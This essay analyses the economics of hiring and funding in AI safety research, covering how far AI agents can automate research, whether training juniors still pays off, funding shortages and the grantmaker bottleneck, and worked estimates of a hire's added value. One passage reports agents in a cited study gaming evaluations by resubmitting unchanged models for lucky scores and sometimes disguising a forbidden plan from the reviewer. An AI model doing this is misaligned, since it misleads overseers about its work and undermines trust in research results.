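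Chen and colleagues suggested that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, tested whether agents could build the benchmarks too. An agent working alone built one so easy that an outside model, Claude Opus 5, scored 98 out of 100. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, the same model scored 83 when a person had given the agent building it a one-sentence aim, and 66 when a person had given that agent detailed instructions and a list of sources. On a benchmark about avoiding ideas that had already failed, the detailed help lowered the score only from 91 to 84.

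The comparison with unaided work is loose because it rests on a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. Still, human guidance made no difference when agents had a benchmark to work towards, but it helped when they had to create the benchmark. For now, a senior researcher who can turn a vague worry about AI into something measurable probably complements these systems.

### Will judgement stay scarce?

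The hiring managers and research leads who spoke to MATS in late 2025 expected demand for juniors who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. They also said senior engineers already used AI tools far more effectively than juniors. Seniors notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that somebody later has to rewrite.

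Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) fits this account. In about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, people typically made most decisions about what to do, and the AI made most decisions about how to do it. The AI did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. Those people may also bring tasks that are easier to delegate, so expertise might not explain the whole difference.

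The opposing view is that AI will soon acquire judgement too, which would make seniors replaceable. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledged that research taste gives people an advantage "for now", but suggested that it might be just another skill that AI will learn in time. The company looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. These figures exaggerate the models' ability compared with people's, since Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. Another Claude model also judged the results.

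*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems and had a separate AI agent run all the experiments, so that only the design and interpretation differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.4). The models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months.

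Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in 540 of the models' solutions, but they found none in the experts' solutions either. A more important limit is that the problems were already defined and came with a fast, reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The test shows that AI is taking over one part of a senior researcher's work, designing experiments. It doesn't measure whether AI can choose a problem worth solving, and Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

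Most of the evidence on AI in safety research comes from the companies that develop these systems, which benefit when people believe AI can do research. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. TASTE is easier to believe because its results are unflattering to Anthropic's own models. The studies by Kirgis, Kanke, Zhong, and Jaffe and Sherburn came from outside the companies, but none followed a working safety team to see what happened when a researcher was missing.

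### Is it still worth training juniors?

If judgement stays scarce, the field will need more seniors, but juniors may no longer be able to earn their keep by running experiments while they learn. The time it takes for training to pay off is

years to break even = L × [1 + c / (p × V)]

where L is the length of training in years, c is its net cost per year, p is the share of trainees who become senior, and V is what each new senior then adds per year.

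Suppose, with invented numbers, that training takes four years, 30% of trainees become senior, and each new senior adds 20 units of research value a year. A trainee uses supervision worth 8 units a year and produces experiments worth 4, for a net loss of 4. Training then breaks even 6.7 years after it begins. If AI can run the experiments, the trainee's work adds nothing and the net loss rises to 8. But if AI also makes seniors two thirds more productive, as in the two-task example, training still breaks even after 7.2 years.

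So training could remain about as worthwhile for the field as before but become even less worthwhile for individual employers, who would get nothing from a trainee for four years.

If AI learns within five years to choose research questions as well as a senior researcher, the four-year training never breaks even. Training someone who needs only one more year to become independent would break even after 1.8 years, assuming the same 30% chance of success. Short training for people close to independence therefore makes sense whether or not AI acquires this judgement, but training complete beginners makes sense only if AI won't acquire it soon.

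People who can check the work may also remain necessary. Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods they reported as results came from cheating. Cheating would be harder to catch in research with no agreed measure of success, and a company that is unsure whether it can trust its AI has a good reason not to let that AI be the only judge of its own safety research.

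## How do funding limits change the value of one more senior researcher?

The value a senior researcher adds depends partly on what her employer would otherwise have done with her salary. As an example with invented numbers, imagine a nonprofit with four senior researchers. Each costs $300,000 a year, produces 2 units of research value and can supervise three juniors. A supervised junior costs $150,000 and produces 1 unit. The nonprofit hires only juniors it can supervise.

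Suppose the organization has $5 million a year. Its four seniors cost $1.2 million, and the twelve juniors they can supervise cost $1.8 million. Together they produce 20 units, and $2 million goes unspent because nobody has time to supervise a thirteenth junior. A fifth senior would produce 2 units herself, and the unspent money would pay for three more juniors under her. She would therefore add 5 units, raising output to 25.

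With only $2.1 million, the nonprofit has $0.9 million left after paying its four seniors. That pays for six juniors, and total output is 14 units. A fifth senior would leave $0.6 million, enough for four juniors. The seniors would then produce 10 units and the juniors 4, for the same total of 14. She adds nothing because her salary would have paid for two juniors who together produce as much as she does. Her ability to supervise doesn't help either, since the other four seniors can already supervise six more juniors than the nonprofit can afford.

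In the formula for added value, this is the case where the post stays empty without her. If she would otherwise do no safety work, she adds v − u, which is 5 − 0 = 5 with $5 million and 2 − 2 = 0 with $2.1 million.

The budget matters much less once the nonprofit has decided to hire a fifth senior and is choosing between two people. If the runner-up would supervise just as well for the same pay but produce only 1.5 units himself, the first choice is worth half a unit more, whichever budget the nonprofit has.

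A shadow price is the extra output gained from one more unit of a scarce resource. With $5 million, the shadow price of money is zero and that of a supervised place is 1 unit. With $2.1 million, an extra place is worth nothing, while each extra $150,000 buys 1 unit, or about 6.7 units per million dollars. One formula covers both cases:

value of one more senior = own output + (places she creates × shadow price of a place) − (salary × shadow price of money)

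The calculation gives 2 + (3 × 1) − 0 = 5 with the larger budget and 2 + 0 − (0.3 × 6.7) ≈ 0 with the smaller one.

The fifth senior still adds nothing at $3 million, but she adds the full 5 units at $3.75 million. An organisation that was right to turn down a good senior applicant last year may therefore benefit greatly from hiring one after a modest grant.

Different pay or productivity changes the answer too.

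| Change to the example | Fifth senior adds, with $5m | Fifth senior adds, with $2.1m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| She costs $0.45m | 5 | −1 |
| She produces 3 units | 6 | 1 |
| Each junior produces half a unit | 3.5 | 1 |
| Each junior costs $0.1m | 5 | −1 |
| Each junior costs $0.3m | 1 | 1 |

A senior researcher's pay matters a great deal to an employer short of money, but not to one that would otherwise leave the money unspent. The last row might describe juniors whose experiments need a lot of computing power. At that cost per junior, even $5 million cannot pay for three juniors under every senior, so the richer nonprofit becomes limited by funding too.

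Idle money also has some value to its funder. If the funder could take it back and get 4 units per million elsewhere, the $0.75 million for the fifth senior and her three juniors could have produced 3 units there, so hiring her would add a net 2 units instead of 5.

### Four things that can run short

An organisation can be short of suitable recruits, money, supervision or funders' attention. A lack of recruits, money or supervision directly limits what it can do with a senior researcher. Funders' attention also matters because a foundation may have plenty of money but nobody free to decide whether a larger grant makes sense.

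| What is scarce | Situation | One more senior adds |
|---|---|---|
| People | $5m, but only six juniors are good enough | 2 |
| Money | $2.1m and many good juniors | 0 |
| Supervision | $5m and many good juniors | 5 |
| Funders' time | $2.1m, with more waiting at a foundation that can't assess a larger grant | 0 |

One more senior researcher is worth two and a half times as much when supervision is scarce as when good juniors are scarce, because in the second case she adds only her own research.

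A shortage of funders' time looks the same to the organisation as a shortage of money, but it has a different fix. If someone at the foundation found a week to approve another $0.9 million, the nonprofit could hire six more juniors and produce 20 units instead of 14. The seniors would then have no time left, so a further $0.9 million would achieve nothing and a fifth senior would be worth a lot.

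A senior researcher might therefore do more good as a grantmaker, finding projects and deciding or recommending which ones a funder should support, than by joining the funding-limited nonprofit. If she approved grants like this one for ten similar nonprofits that would otherwise have waited a year for the money, she would add 60 units. If those nonprofits were short of supervisors rather than funding, she would add none.

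### Seniors who bring money with them

Suppose the fifth senior comes to the poorer nonprofit with a grant that covers her own salary. The nonprofit keeps all six juniors, and she adds her 2 units. If the grant also pays for three more juniors, for a total of $0.75 million, output rises by 5 units. But without her, the same $0.75 million would have paid for five more juniors, who would also have produced 5 units. So she deserves credit for the gain only if the nonprofit couldn't have had the money without her.

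A researcher's effect on funding also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If a donor admires a researcher and so moves $0.75 million to her organisation from another safety organisation that is also short of money, she adds nothing overall if both would use it equally well. If she persuades him to give the money to AI safety instead of an opera house, she adds nearly all of it to the field's funding.

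Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes the funding of Timaeus, a research organisation. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors, people with knowledge of the field who give away other donors' money, gave $143,000 to start it. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant that funder had ever made. Manifund was raising money for more regranting and chose this example because it had gone well. How much the founders added depends on what Coefficient Giving would otherwise have done with the $160 million. If the money would have gone unspent for lack of good projects, the founders added most of what it pays for.

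### Which shortage people worried about

In November 2015 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours urged readers to pay more attention to talent gaps than to funding gaps. He reasoned that a few large donors, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, wanted to give more than they could find good uses for. Employers' high valuations of their staff in 2017 and 2018 seemed to confirm this view. Many people concluded that the field needed them, but then couldn't get a job. In late 2018 Todd wrote that the gaps were for particular skills and had never meant a general shortage of able people. A few months later, an essay on the EA Forum argued that the real shortage was of people to vet projects, an early version of the current complaint about grantmakers.

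In 2022, money looked abundant. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a new Future Fund, which committed over $100 million in a few months, part of it to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later tried to recover some of the grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) temporarily paused most new commitments in this area and raised its standards.

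A sudden funding cut falls mainly on juniors. If the nonprofit in the example had grown to five seniors and fifteen juniors, at a cost of $3.75 million a year, and its budget then fell to $2.1 million, it could keep all five seniors but only four juniors. The fifth senior, who had been adding 5 units, would now add nothing, because her salary could have kept two more juniors who would have produced as much.

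Funding was tighter in the following years. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, reported that it was unusually short of money. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an online post counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The count may cover only part of the year, so it is weak evidence of the total. But if the share is about right, a senior researcher working on anything else was competing for less than a third of the largest funder's technical grants.

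### The money in late 2026

Funding has since grown very fast. The mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* collects estimates for the main funders, though many are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
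| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | about $29m | about $50m | 8 |
| **Total** | **about $550m** | **about $1,800m** | **109** |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to about 56%, even though its giving more than doubles. The totals include some money twice, for example when one funder gives through another. They also omit some unpublished grants and lack 2026 estimates for two of the smaller funders.

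If about 1,400 people work on AI safety, $1.8 billion comes to nearly $1.3 million each, and many of them work for companies or governments and need no grants. The figure is this high partly because funders often count a multi-year grant in the year they make it, and because grants also pay for computing power, training and political advocacy. Even so, it is hard to believe that the field as a whole is short of money in the way it was in 2023.

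The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, is the biggest new donor. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba presented AI resilience as the foundation's next major programme after life sciences and jobs. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so much of the $250 million may pay for work that has little to do with safety research.

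Donations of Anthropic shares could matter far more. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described the next wave of money as dependent on the AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the company had priced them at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into its own charitable fund. About half its staff have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give and one for each that newer employees give. One estimate valued the fund, the pledges and the matching shares at a total of $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but those promises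 are not legally binding.

The $144 billion is for every kind of charity, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If 1% did, spread over ten years, it would add $144 million a year, less than Longview alone expects to give in 2026. If 10% did, it would add $1.4 billion a year and nearly double the present total.

The money won't arrive all at once either. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some have moved shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money set aside for charity with no deadline for passing it on. As the share price dropped between 19 and 23 November, the estimated total also fell by $12 billion, more than six times what all the funders in the table expect to give this year. A safety organisation that hires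 because it expects Anthropic donations would be taking the same kind of risk as those that relied on FTX.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. The table's figure is higher because it also counts other staff at these funders, and because the funders have been hiring.

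Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, thinks a shortage of grantmakers is now the main obstacle. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), which he posted as lukeprog, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money usually goes unspent for another year. When a strong candidate declines, Coefficient Giving often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one, since it regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned for. In the terms used here, it hires grantmakers to something close to a fixed standard, so each is hard to replace.

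His post was a job advert, which is a reason for caution. The $30 million is also about twice the 2026 average that the table implies for Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff ($1 billion divided by 70 is about $14 million). Some of those 70 don't make grants, so the average per grantmaker is higher, but a new grantmaker would also direct some money that colleagues would have directed anyway.

Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors who first funded Timaeus, doubted in a comment that grantmakers were in short supply. Using figures of 1,400 people in the field and about 50 grantmakers, he calculated 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would cover fewer than three organisations, and many grants are renewals that need little study. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that grantmakers should be compared with the people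 who could do safety work if funded. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and thought plentiful money might even be a reason for grantmakers to do safety work themselves.

The ratio can't settle this because the two sides are thinking of different jobs. Checking an application takes days, but Coefficient Giving increasingly identifies what the field lacks, looks for someone to found an organisation that would provide it, and helps that person get started, which can take months. To free staff for this work, it closed one open call for proposals. Researchers with a good idea of their own therefore lost a way to apply while total funding was rising, which fits Muehlhauser's account better than Abramovitch's.

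Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't examine grants less thoroughly. Hazell had the impression that funders were already less strict than they had been a year earlier. Whether they should go further depends on how harmful a bad grant is and how much worse quick decisions are than slow ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse quick decisions are, although funders could by giving the same applications to a fast reviewer and a slow one.

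Some grantmakers come straight from university, so the job doesn't always require years in AI safety. But Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers for them. Funders are short of supervisors too, and a senior researcher who could manage grantmakers might be worth more at a funder than in either version of the nonprofit.

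### Saturated and short of money at the same time

People in the field disagree about whether more money would help. A leader of MATS wrote in 2026 that fellowships and most other ways of helping AI safety were saturated with funding. But he also thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment because its attempts to raise money had largely failed. The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

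The Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, hires temporary evaluators who spend a month or two deciding on millions of dollars of grants. Alexander was baffled, and asked why Coefficient Giving needs so many specialists if this approach works, and why Tallinn's fund should exist if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving likes might still be short of money. It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on one. Its next project may be good but fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its request. He also said he sometimes had private information that made him doubt a project the other fund had supported. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving share its reasons with the other fund, which would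 take little effort and might prevent a misleading refusal from harming good projects.

When one funder provides more than half the money, a dollar from that funder and a dollar from anyone else can have very different shadow prices. Suppose the nonprofit with $2.1 million gets half of it from Coefficient Giving and won't accept more than half. Coefficient Giving might be willing to give more, but the limit prevents it. If a new donor gives $0.45 million, Coefficient Giving can match it, so each outside dollar adds two dollars to the budget, and the resulting $0.9 million pays for six juniors.

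This makes one of Coefficient Giving's claims more plausible. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it estimates that it can usually point outside donors to projects that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last projects Good Ventures funds. One reason is that Good Ventures is poorly placed to support some areas and organisations, for instance because of how its support would look. Coefficient Giving was asking other donors for money when it made this estimate, but it was also admitting that the largest donor leaves some of the best projects unfunded.

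So the MATS leader and the people who can't get a grant may both be right. An organisation that suits the largest funder can have unspent money while it searches for supervisors, and a senior researcher who joins it may add 5 units. An organisation whose work is politically awkward, or unfamiliar to the few dozen people who make funding decisions, has to compete for the remaining money, and a senior researcher on full salary may add nothing there. But if she is the only person who can explain the work to a new donor, she may add more there than anywhere else.

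This gap should narrow if the new donors think differently from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive has said he doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role as funding grows. But if Anthropic's employees mostly follow Coefficient Giving's advice, or that of advisers who think like its staff, the same projects could stay unpopular with donors even when several times as much money is available.

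### Could higher pay buy the missing seniors?

If an organisation has $2 million unspent and needs a senior researcher, the obvious response is to offer higher pay. In the example, it could pay all five seniors $0.55 million each, nearly double, and still afford fifteen juniors. That would at least bring its pay close to that of the AI companies. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness post at $555,000 plus equity. METR's 2025 adverts for researchers offered roughly $260,000 to $440,000, and the UK's AI Security Institute mostly offered between £65,000 and £145,000. Researchers funded by individual grants have often received far less.

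Most of the pay gap between Anthropic and nonprofits comes from equity rather than salary. The shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity were worth an estimated $23 billion at the time of the listing. About half of its 5,300 staff have made pledges, so the average pledge is close to $9 million. A few early employees probably account for much of the total, but no nonprofit salary can compete with the shares they have kept.

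Raising pay is also expensive because existing staff usually expect the same. If s is again the elasticity of supply, this time of senior researchers, then

cost of one more senior = salary × (1 + 1/s)

At a salary of $0.3 million, one more senior researcher costs $0.6 million a year if s is 1. One employer in the 2017 survey guessed that a 50% raise would bring in 10% more hires. That implies an s of about 0.2, which would raise the cost to $1.8 million a year.

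Whether this is worth paying depends on what else the funder could do with the money. In an organisation short of supervision, the new senior and her three juniors produce 5 units. If the funder's next-best project costs $0.15 million per unit, those 5 units are worth $0.75 million to it. Subtracting $0.45 million for the juniors leaves $0.3 million, so it should pay her no more than the ordinary salary. If the next-best project costs $0.4 million per unit, she is worth up to $1.55 million. That easily justifies paying more when s is 1, but still not when s is 0.2. High salaries make sense for a funder that has run out of good cheap projects, and several funders may soon be in that position.

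The value of one more senior researcher depends even more on where they come from. If two safety nonprofits bid for the same researcher, the one that hires them gains mostly what the other loses, and both end up paying more. Higher pay enlarges the field only if it attracts people who would otherwise work on something else, such as machine learning professors or engineers building ordinary AI products, or keeps someone who was about to leave. Even then, newcomers may need time before they can choose good safety questions or supervise anyone.

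A nonprofit can sometimes use money to increase supervision without hiring another senior. Suppose an assistant costs $0.1 million and takes over enough meetings, hiring and paperwork that one senior can guide a fourth junior. The richer nonprofit can't find a fifth senior, but four assistants and four more juniors would cost $1 million and add 4 units, nearly as many as that senior would add.

Anthropic's listing may eventually help small nonprofits with pay, because senior researchers who have sold their shares could afford to work for one for free, or even pay for their own juniors. In the version of the example with $2.1 million, such a researcher would add 2 units instead of none, or 5 if she brought three juniors with her. AI safety as a whole would gain only if the good she did at the nonprofit exceeded the loss to Anthropic's safety work. Few researchers can do this before spring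 2027, when most employees will first be free to sell.

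## What do estimates for three typical hires look like?

The estimates below are for three people with job offers. One has just finished a fellowship and could take an oversubscribed junior post at a nonprofit. Another is a senior researcher who could lead a new team at a nonprofit with spare funding. The third is an experienced engineer who could join a safety team at an AI company. A typical junior researcher is assumed to produce 10 units of research value a year. Each cell gives a low, a middle and a high value.

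| Input | Junior | Senior | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| v: what the hire produces in the job | 6 / 10 / 15 | 20 / 44 / 60 | 5 / 15 / 25 |
| w: what the runner-up would produce, as a share of v | 67% / 90% / 97% | 55% / 70% / 90% | 70% / 90% / 100% |
| q: chance that the post stays empty | 0 / 5% / 14% | 15% / 60% / 100% | 0 / 20% / 100% |
| u: what the money and supervision achieve if it does | 0 / 3 / 6 | 0 / 10 / 30 | 0 / 1 / 5 |
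| D: what the runner-up does when not hired | 0 / 2 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 28 | −3 / 0 / 6 |
| A: what the hire would otherwise have done | 0 / 2 / 6 | 0 / 20 / 40 | −3 / 0 / 10 |

Only the runner-up's share has much data behind it, and even that is indirect. For the junior, the low value of 67% is the average from Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey. The middle value of 90% starts from the exponential distribution's 81% for 100 applicants and halves the gap to 100%, because employers judge newcomers poorly. The high value is roughly the ratio of the eleventh-best applicant to the tenth-best in a large round. For the senior, 70% is close to the survey average, 55% is the log-normal figure for ten applicants, and 90% is a guess. The engineer's 100% is for implementation work that a current employee could do equally well, and the other two values are guesses.

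The chances of an empty post come from the formula for q, but the number of other suitable applicants used in it is a guess. The junior's chance is 5% if there are three on average and 14% if there are two. The senior's is 60% if there is half a person on average, and 100% if the employer hires to a fixed standard. The engineer's range covers every possibility because nobody outside the companies knows which rule they follow.

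Everything else is a guess, though some guesses follow from earlier examples. The senior's 44 units are 20 from her own research and 8 from each of three juniors, who each produce 10 but would have produced 2 elsewhere. At the low end she supervises nobody, and at the high end five juniors. The high value of u is what a funder's next-best project would have achieved with the money for her team. If she stays in her current job, she produces 20 units if it is in safety, 40 if she already leads a safety team there, and none if it is outside the field. The senior runner-up's alternatives are worth 70% of hers. The engineer's −3 is for ordinary product work that does some harm by speeding up AI.

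With the middle values, the arithmetic is:

| Step | Junior | Senior | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 10 | 44 | 15 |
| − (1−q)w | −8.55 | −12.32 | −10.8 |
| − qu | −0.15 | −6 | −0.2 |
| + (1−q)D | +1.9 | +5.6 | 0 |
| − A | −2 | −20 | 0 |
| **Added value per year** | **1.2** | **11.3** | **4.0** |

The senior hire produces 4.4 times as much in her job as the junior hire does in his or hers, but hiring her adds about nine times as much. Hiring the engineer adds more than three times as much as hiring the junior, mostly because he is leaving work that does nothing for safety.

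### Which inputs matter most?

The next table sets one input at a time to its low and then its high value, and keeps the others at their middle values. The runner-up's output is a share of v, so it changes with v.

| Input changed | Junior (1.2) | Senior (11.3) | Engineer (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.6 to 1.9 | −6.0 to 22.8 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| w as a share of v | 3.4 to 0.5 | 13.9 to 7.8 | 6.4 to 2.8 |
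| q | 1.0 to 1.6 | 8.2 to 14.0 | 1.5 to 14.0 |
| u | 1.4 to 1.1 | 17.3 to −0.7 | 4.2 to 3.2 |
| D | −0.7 to 5.0 | 5.7 to 16.9 | 1.6 to 8.8 |
| A | 3.2 to −2.8 | 31.3 to −8.7 | 7.0 to −6.0 |

In all three cases, the result depends most on what the hire would otherwise have done, which the hire usually knows better than anyone else. Applicants and employers argue mostly about how much better the first choice is than the runner-up, which affects the result much less.

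For the junior hire, the runner-up's alternative matters almost as much as her own. But if one has a good alternative, the other probably does too, since both are recent fellows looking for the same kind of work. If both would otherwise do nothing useful, she adds 1.3 units, and if both would do 6 units of good elsewhere, she adds 1.0. So an applicant who doesn't know how good the junior job market is can still be fairly sure that her added value is small. The main exception is if she is much better than the runner-up.

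The value of the senior hire depends heavily on whether she will lead a team. If she would only do her own research, the move makes things worse by 6 units, because she was already doing equally good research elsewhere. The chance of an empty post matters surprisingly little, because the runner-up produces 30.8 units if the nonprofit hires him, and he and the unspent money still achieve a total of 24 if it doesn't.

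An engineer leaving ordinary software work already knows that A is about zero. He most needs to find out whether the company would have filled the post without him. He adds 1.5 units if it certainly would have, and 14 if it would have left the post empty.

### The senior case without the money

If the nonprofit is short of money, the senior researcher can't bring any juniors with her, so v falls to 20 and the runner-up's output to 14. Her salary would have paid for two juniors under the existing seniors, and each would have added 8 units, so u rises to 16. With the other inputs unchanged:

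added value = 20 − (0.4 × 14) − (0.6 × 16) + (0.4 × 14) − 20 = −9.6

The same person who added 11.3 units now does harm by moving. A sensible employer wouldn't hire the runner-up, since two juniors would add more than he would. That makes q 100%, and her added value falls to −16.

If she comes from outside AI safety, A is zero and she adds 4 units even at a nonprofit that would otherwise have hired the two juniors. A senior researcher therefore has more reason to ask about the budget before moving if she already has a good safety job than if she is trying to enter the field.

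### What to ask the employer

As well as asking what the employer would do without them, as 80,000 Hours advised, candidates can ask more specific questions to replace guesses in the table:

- What happened the last time somebody turned down a job like this one?
- Would you make an offer to the next person, advertise again, or give the work to existing staff?
- How many others in the final set would you have been happy to hire, and did you make them offers too?
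- What are they likely to do now?
- If nobody took the post, what would happen to the salary and the supervisor's time?

The first two questions are about q and w. For example, if the employer would advertise again and the new search would take four months of the three years the hire would have stayed, q is 11%. The third question helps distinguish employers with a fixed number of posts from those with a fixed standard. If a safety team at an AI company has made offers to everyone good enough, the engineer's added value is close to 14.

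An employer that has just made an offer wants the candidate to accept, so it may say that nobody else came close. What it did when earlier candidates declined is better evidence than its prediction of what it would do now. It may reasonably refuse to discuss other applicants, but it can usually give a number without names. A candidate could ask whether it will recommend the other finalists elsewhere, as *More sharing of top candidates* proposes. If a recommendation gets a junior runner-up into work worth 6 units instead of 2, the first choice's added value rises from 1.2 to 5.0.

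Employers can ask themselves similar questions. One reader of the 2024 survey pointed out that, taken literally, its averages mean an organisation would be equally happy with its first choice for about two thirds of the week or its runner-up full time, at the same salary. They also imply that an organisation with three places to fill would have little preference between hiring only its top two choices and hiring its third, fourth and fifth. An employer that would be very reluctant to make either trade should raise its estimate of the runner-up's value.

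The same reader compared hiring with the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose sections are each scored from 200 to 800. In 2010, after decades of refinement, the typical error in the difference between two people's section scores was 40 to 45 points. The SAT can't reliably identify the best reader in a group of good students, and a hiring round with a few subjective exercises is unlikely to do better. An employer could check by having two people score the finalists separately. If they disagree about who came first, the runner-up's share should be close to 100%.

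Before making an offer, an employer should also write down what it would do if the candidate declined. It could then compare those plans with what happened when candidates did decline.

### Should people stay away because others have applied?

Some people don't apply for a job because they assume that somebody better has. This is called the candidate bystander effect, after the way people in a crowd are slower to help a stranger because someone else might. One person who often talks to job-seekers in effective altruism heard this reasoning about once a week. Some job-seekers thought that better candidates would apply. Others thought that they were only slightly better than the next person and so would add almost nothing, but if the next person reasons the same way, neither applies.

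The person job-seekers had confided in thought adverts made this worse by insisting on only the very best, and suggested that employers reread theirs as someone with impostor syndrome would. People seemed to stay away regardless of skill, including some who would have got the job. This is one person's impression, and we can't tell from conversations with people who didn't apply how often they included the would-be runner-up. But 80,000 Hours has also said that it often had to press its own best candidates to apply, because they were busy or underrated themselves.

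The effect should be worse for senior posts, because fewer people are suitable for them. Suppose each suitable person has a 60% chance of not applying. The chance that none of them applies is 8% (0.6⁵) if there are five and 36% if there are only two. Both figures would be higher if the same advert discouraged them all.

A senior candidate can be useful even if she is the second choice. If the first choice has a 30% chance of declining, a good runner-up adds 0.3 × (30.8 − 10 − 14), or about 2 units, compared with having nobody else to hire. For an oversubscribed junior post, the field loses little if one more good applicant doesn't apply.

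A large number of applicants reduces each person's chance of getting the job. 80,000 Hours says that, if ability follows a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average has a 10% chance of being the best of 100 applicants, and someone one standard deviation above average has the same chance among ten. The first figure is right, but the second should be 21%. Applying can still be worthwhile at these odds, because an application takes a few hours or days and the job lasts for years.

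Someone who had avoided these jobs for many years raised the more serious objection that a candidate can't tell how reliable the interviews were, how far ahead of the runner-up she is, or what the runner-up will do if she takes the job. The runner-up may turn to work that makes AI more powerful, or run out of money and give up on doing good. In the first case, the candidate might do better to decline. For example, if the junior hire's runner-up would do 6 units of harm elsewhere, the junior hire's added value falls from 1.2 to −6.4.

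The reply was that she should talk to the organisation instead of working it out at home, and that she will sometimes hear there is no runner-up. That is good advice for estimating q, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the employer doesn't know how far ahead of the runner-up she is either, and knows even less about the runner-up's plans. Still, her ignorance is a reason to use middle values rather than assume the worst. It is also a better reason to think hard about an offer than to not apply, since she can find out most of what she needs only by going through the hiring process.

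The top score in a large pool usually contains more luck than the top score in a small one. This weakens the objector's other argument, that it is fairly safe to accept a job that hundreds of good people had applied for because nobody would come top of so many by luck.

### A published estimate of a whole career

None of these figures measures how much a unit of research is worth. In 2022 Jordan Taylor, a doctoral student in quantum physics considering a move into AI safety, tried to estimate this for a whole career. Taylor divided the chance that AI safety researchers would avert a disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average researcher's contribution, not what one more person adds. A field of 500 people is probably much more than half as likely to succeed as a field of 1,000.

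Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. It assumes that each newcomer adds slightly less than the one before, at a rate set by how much the field would lose if it were half the size. If N is the number of researchers and k is the rate of decline, this works out as

value of one more researcher ÷ average value = kN / (e^(kN) − 1)

If half as many researchers would achieve two thirds as much, one more researcher adds 46% of the average researcher's contribution. If they would achieve 80% as much, one more adds only 18%. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know how output grows with the number of researchers. An organisation may achieve what none of its members could alone, in which case one more person could add more than the average.

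Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, made a newer estimate as a first-year university student choosing between safety research and earning money to donate. It concludes that an early-career researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to the health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, which save a life for about $4,000. The main inputs are:

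- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% cut in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles
- 90 billion present and future people at stake, after discounting for other dangers
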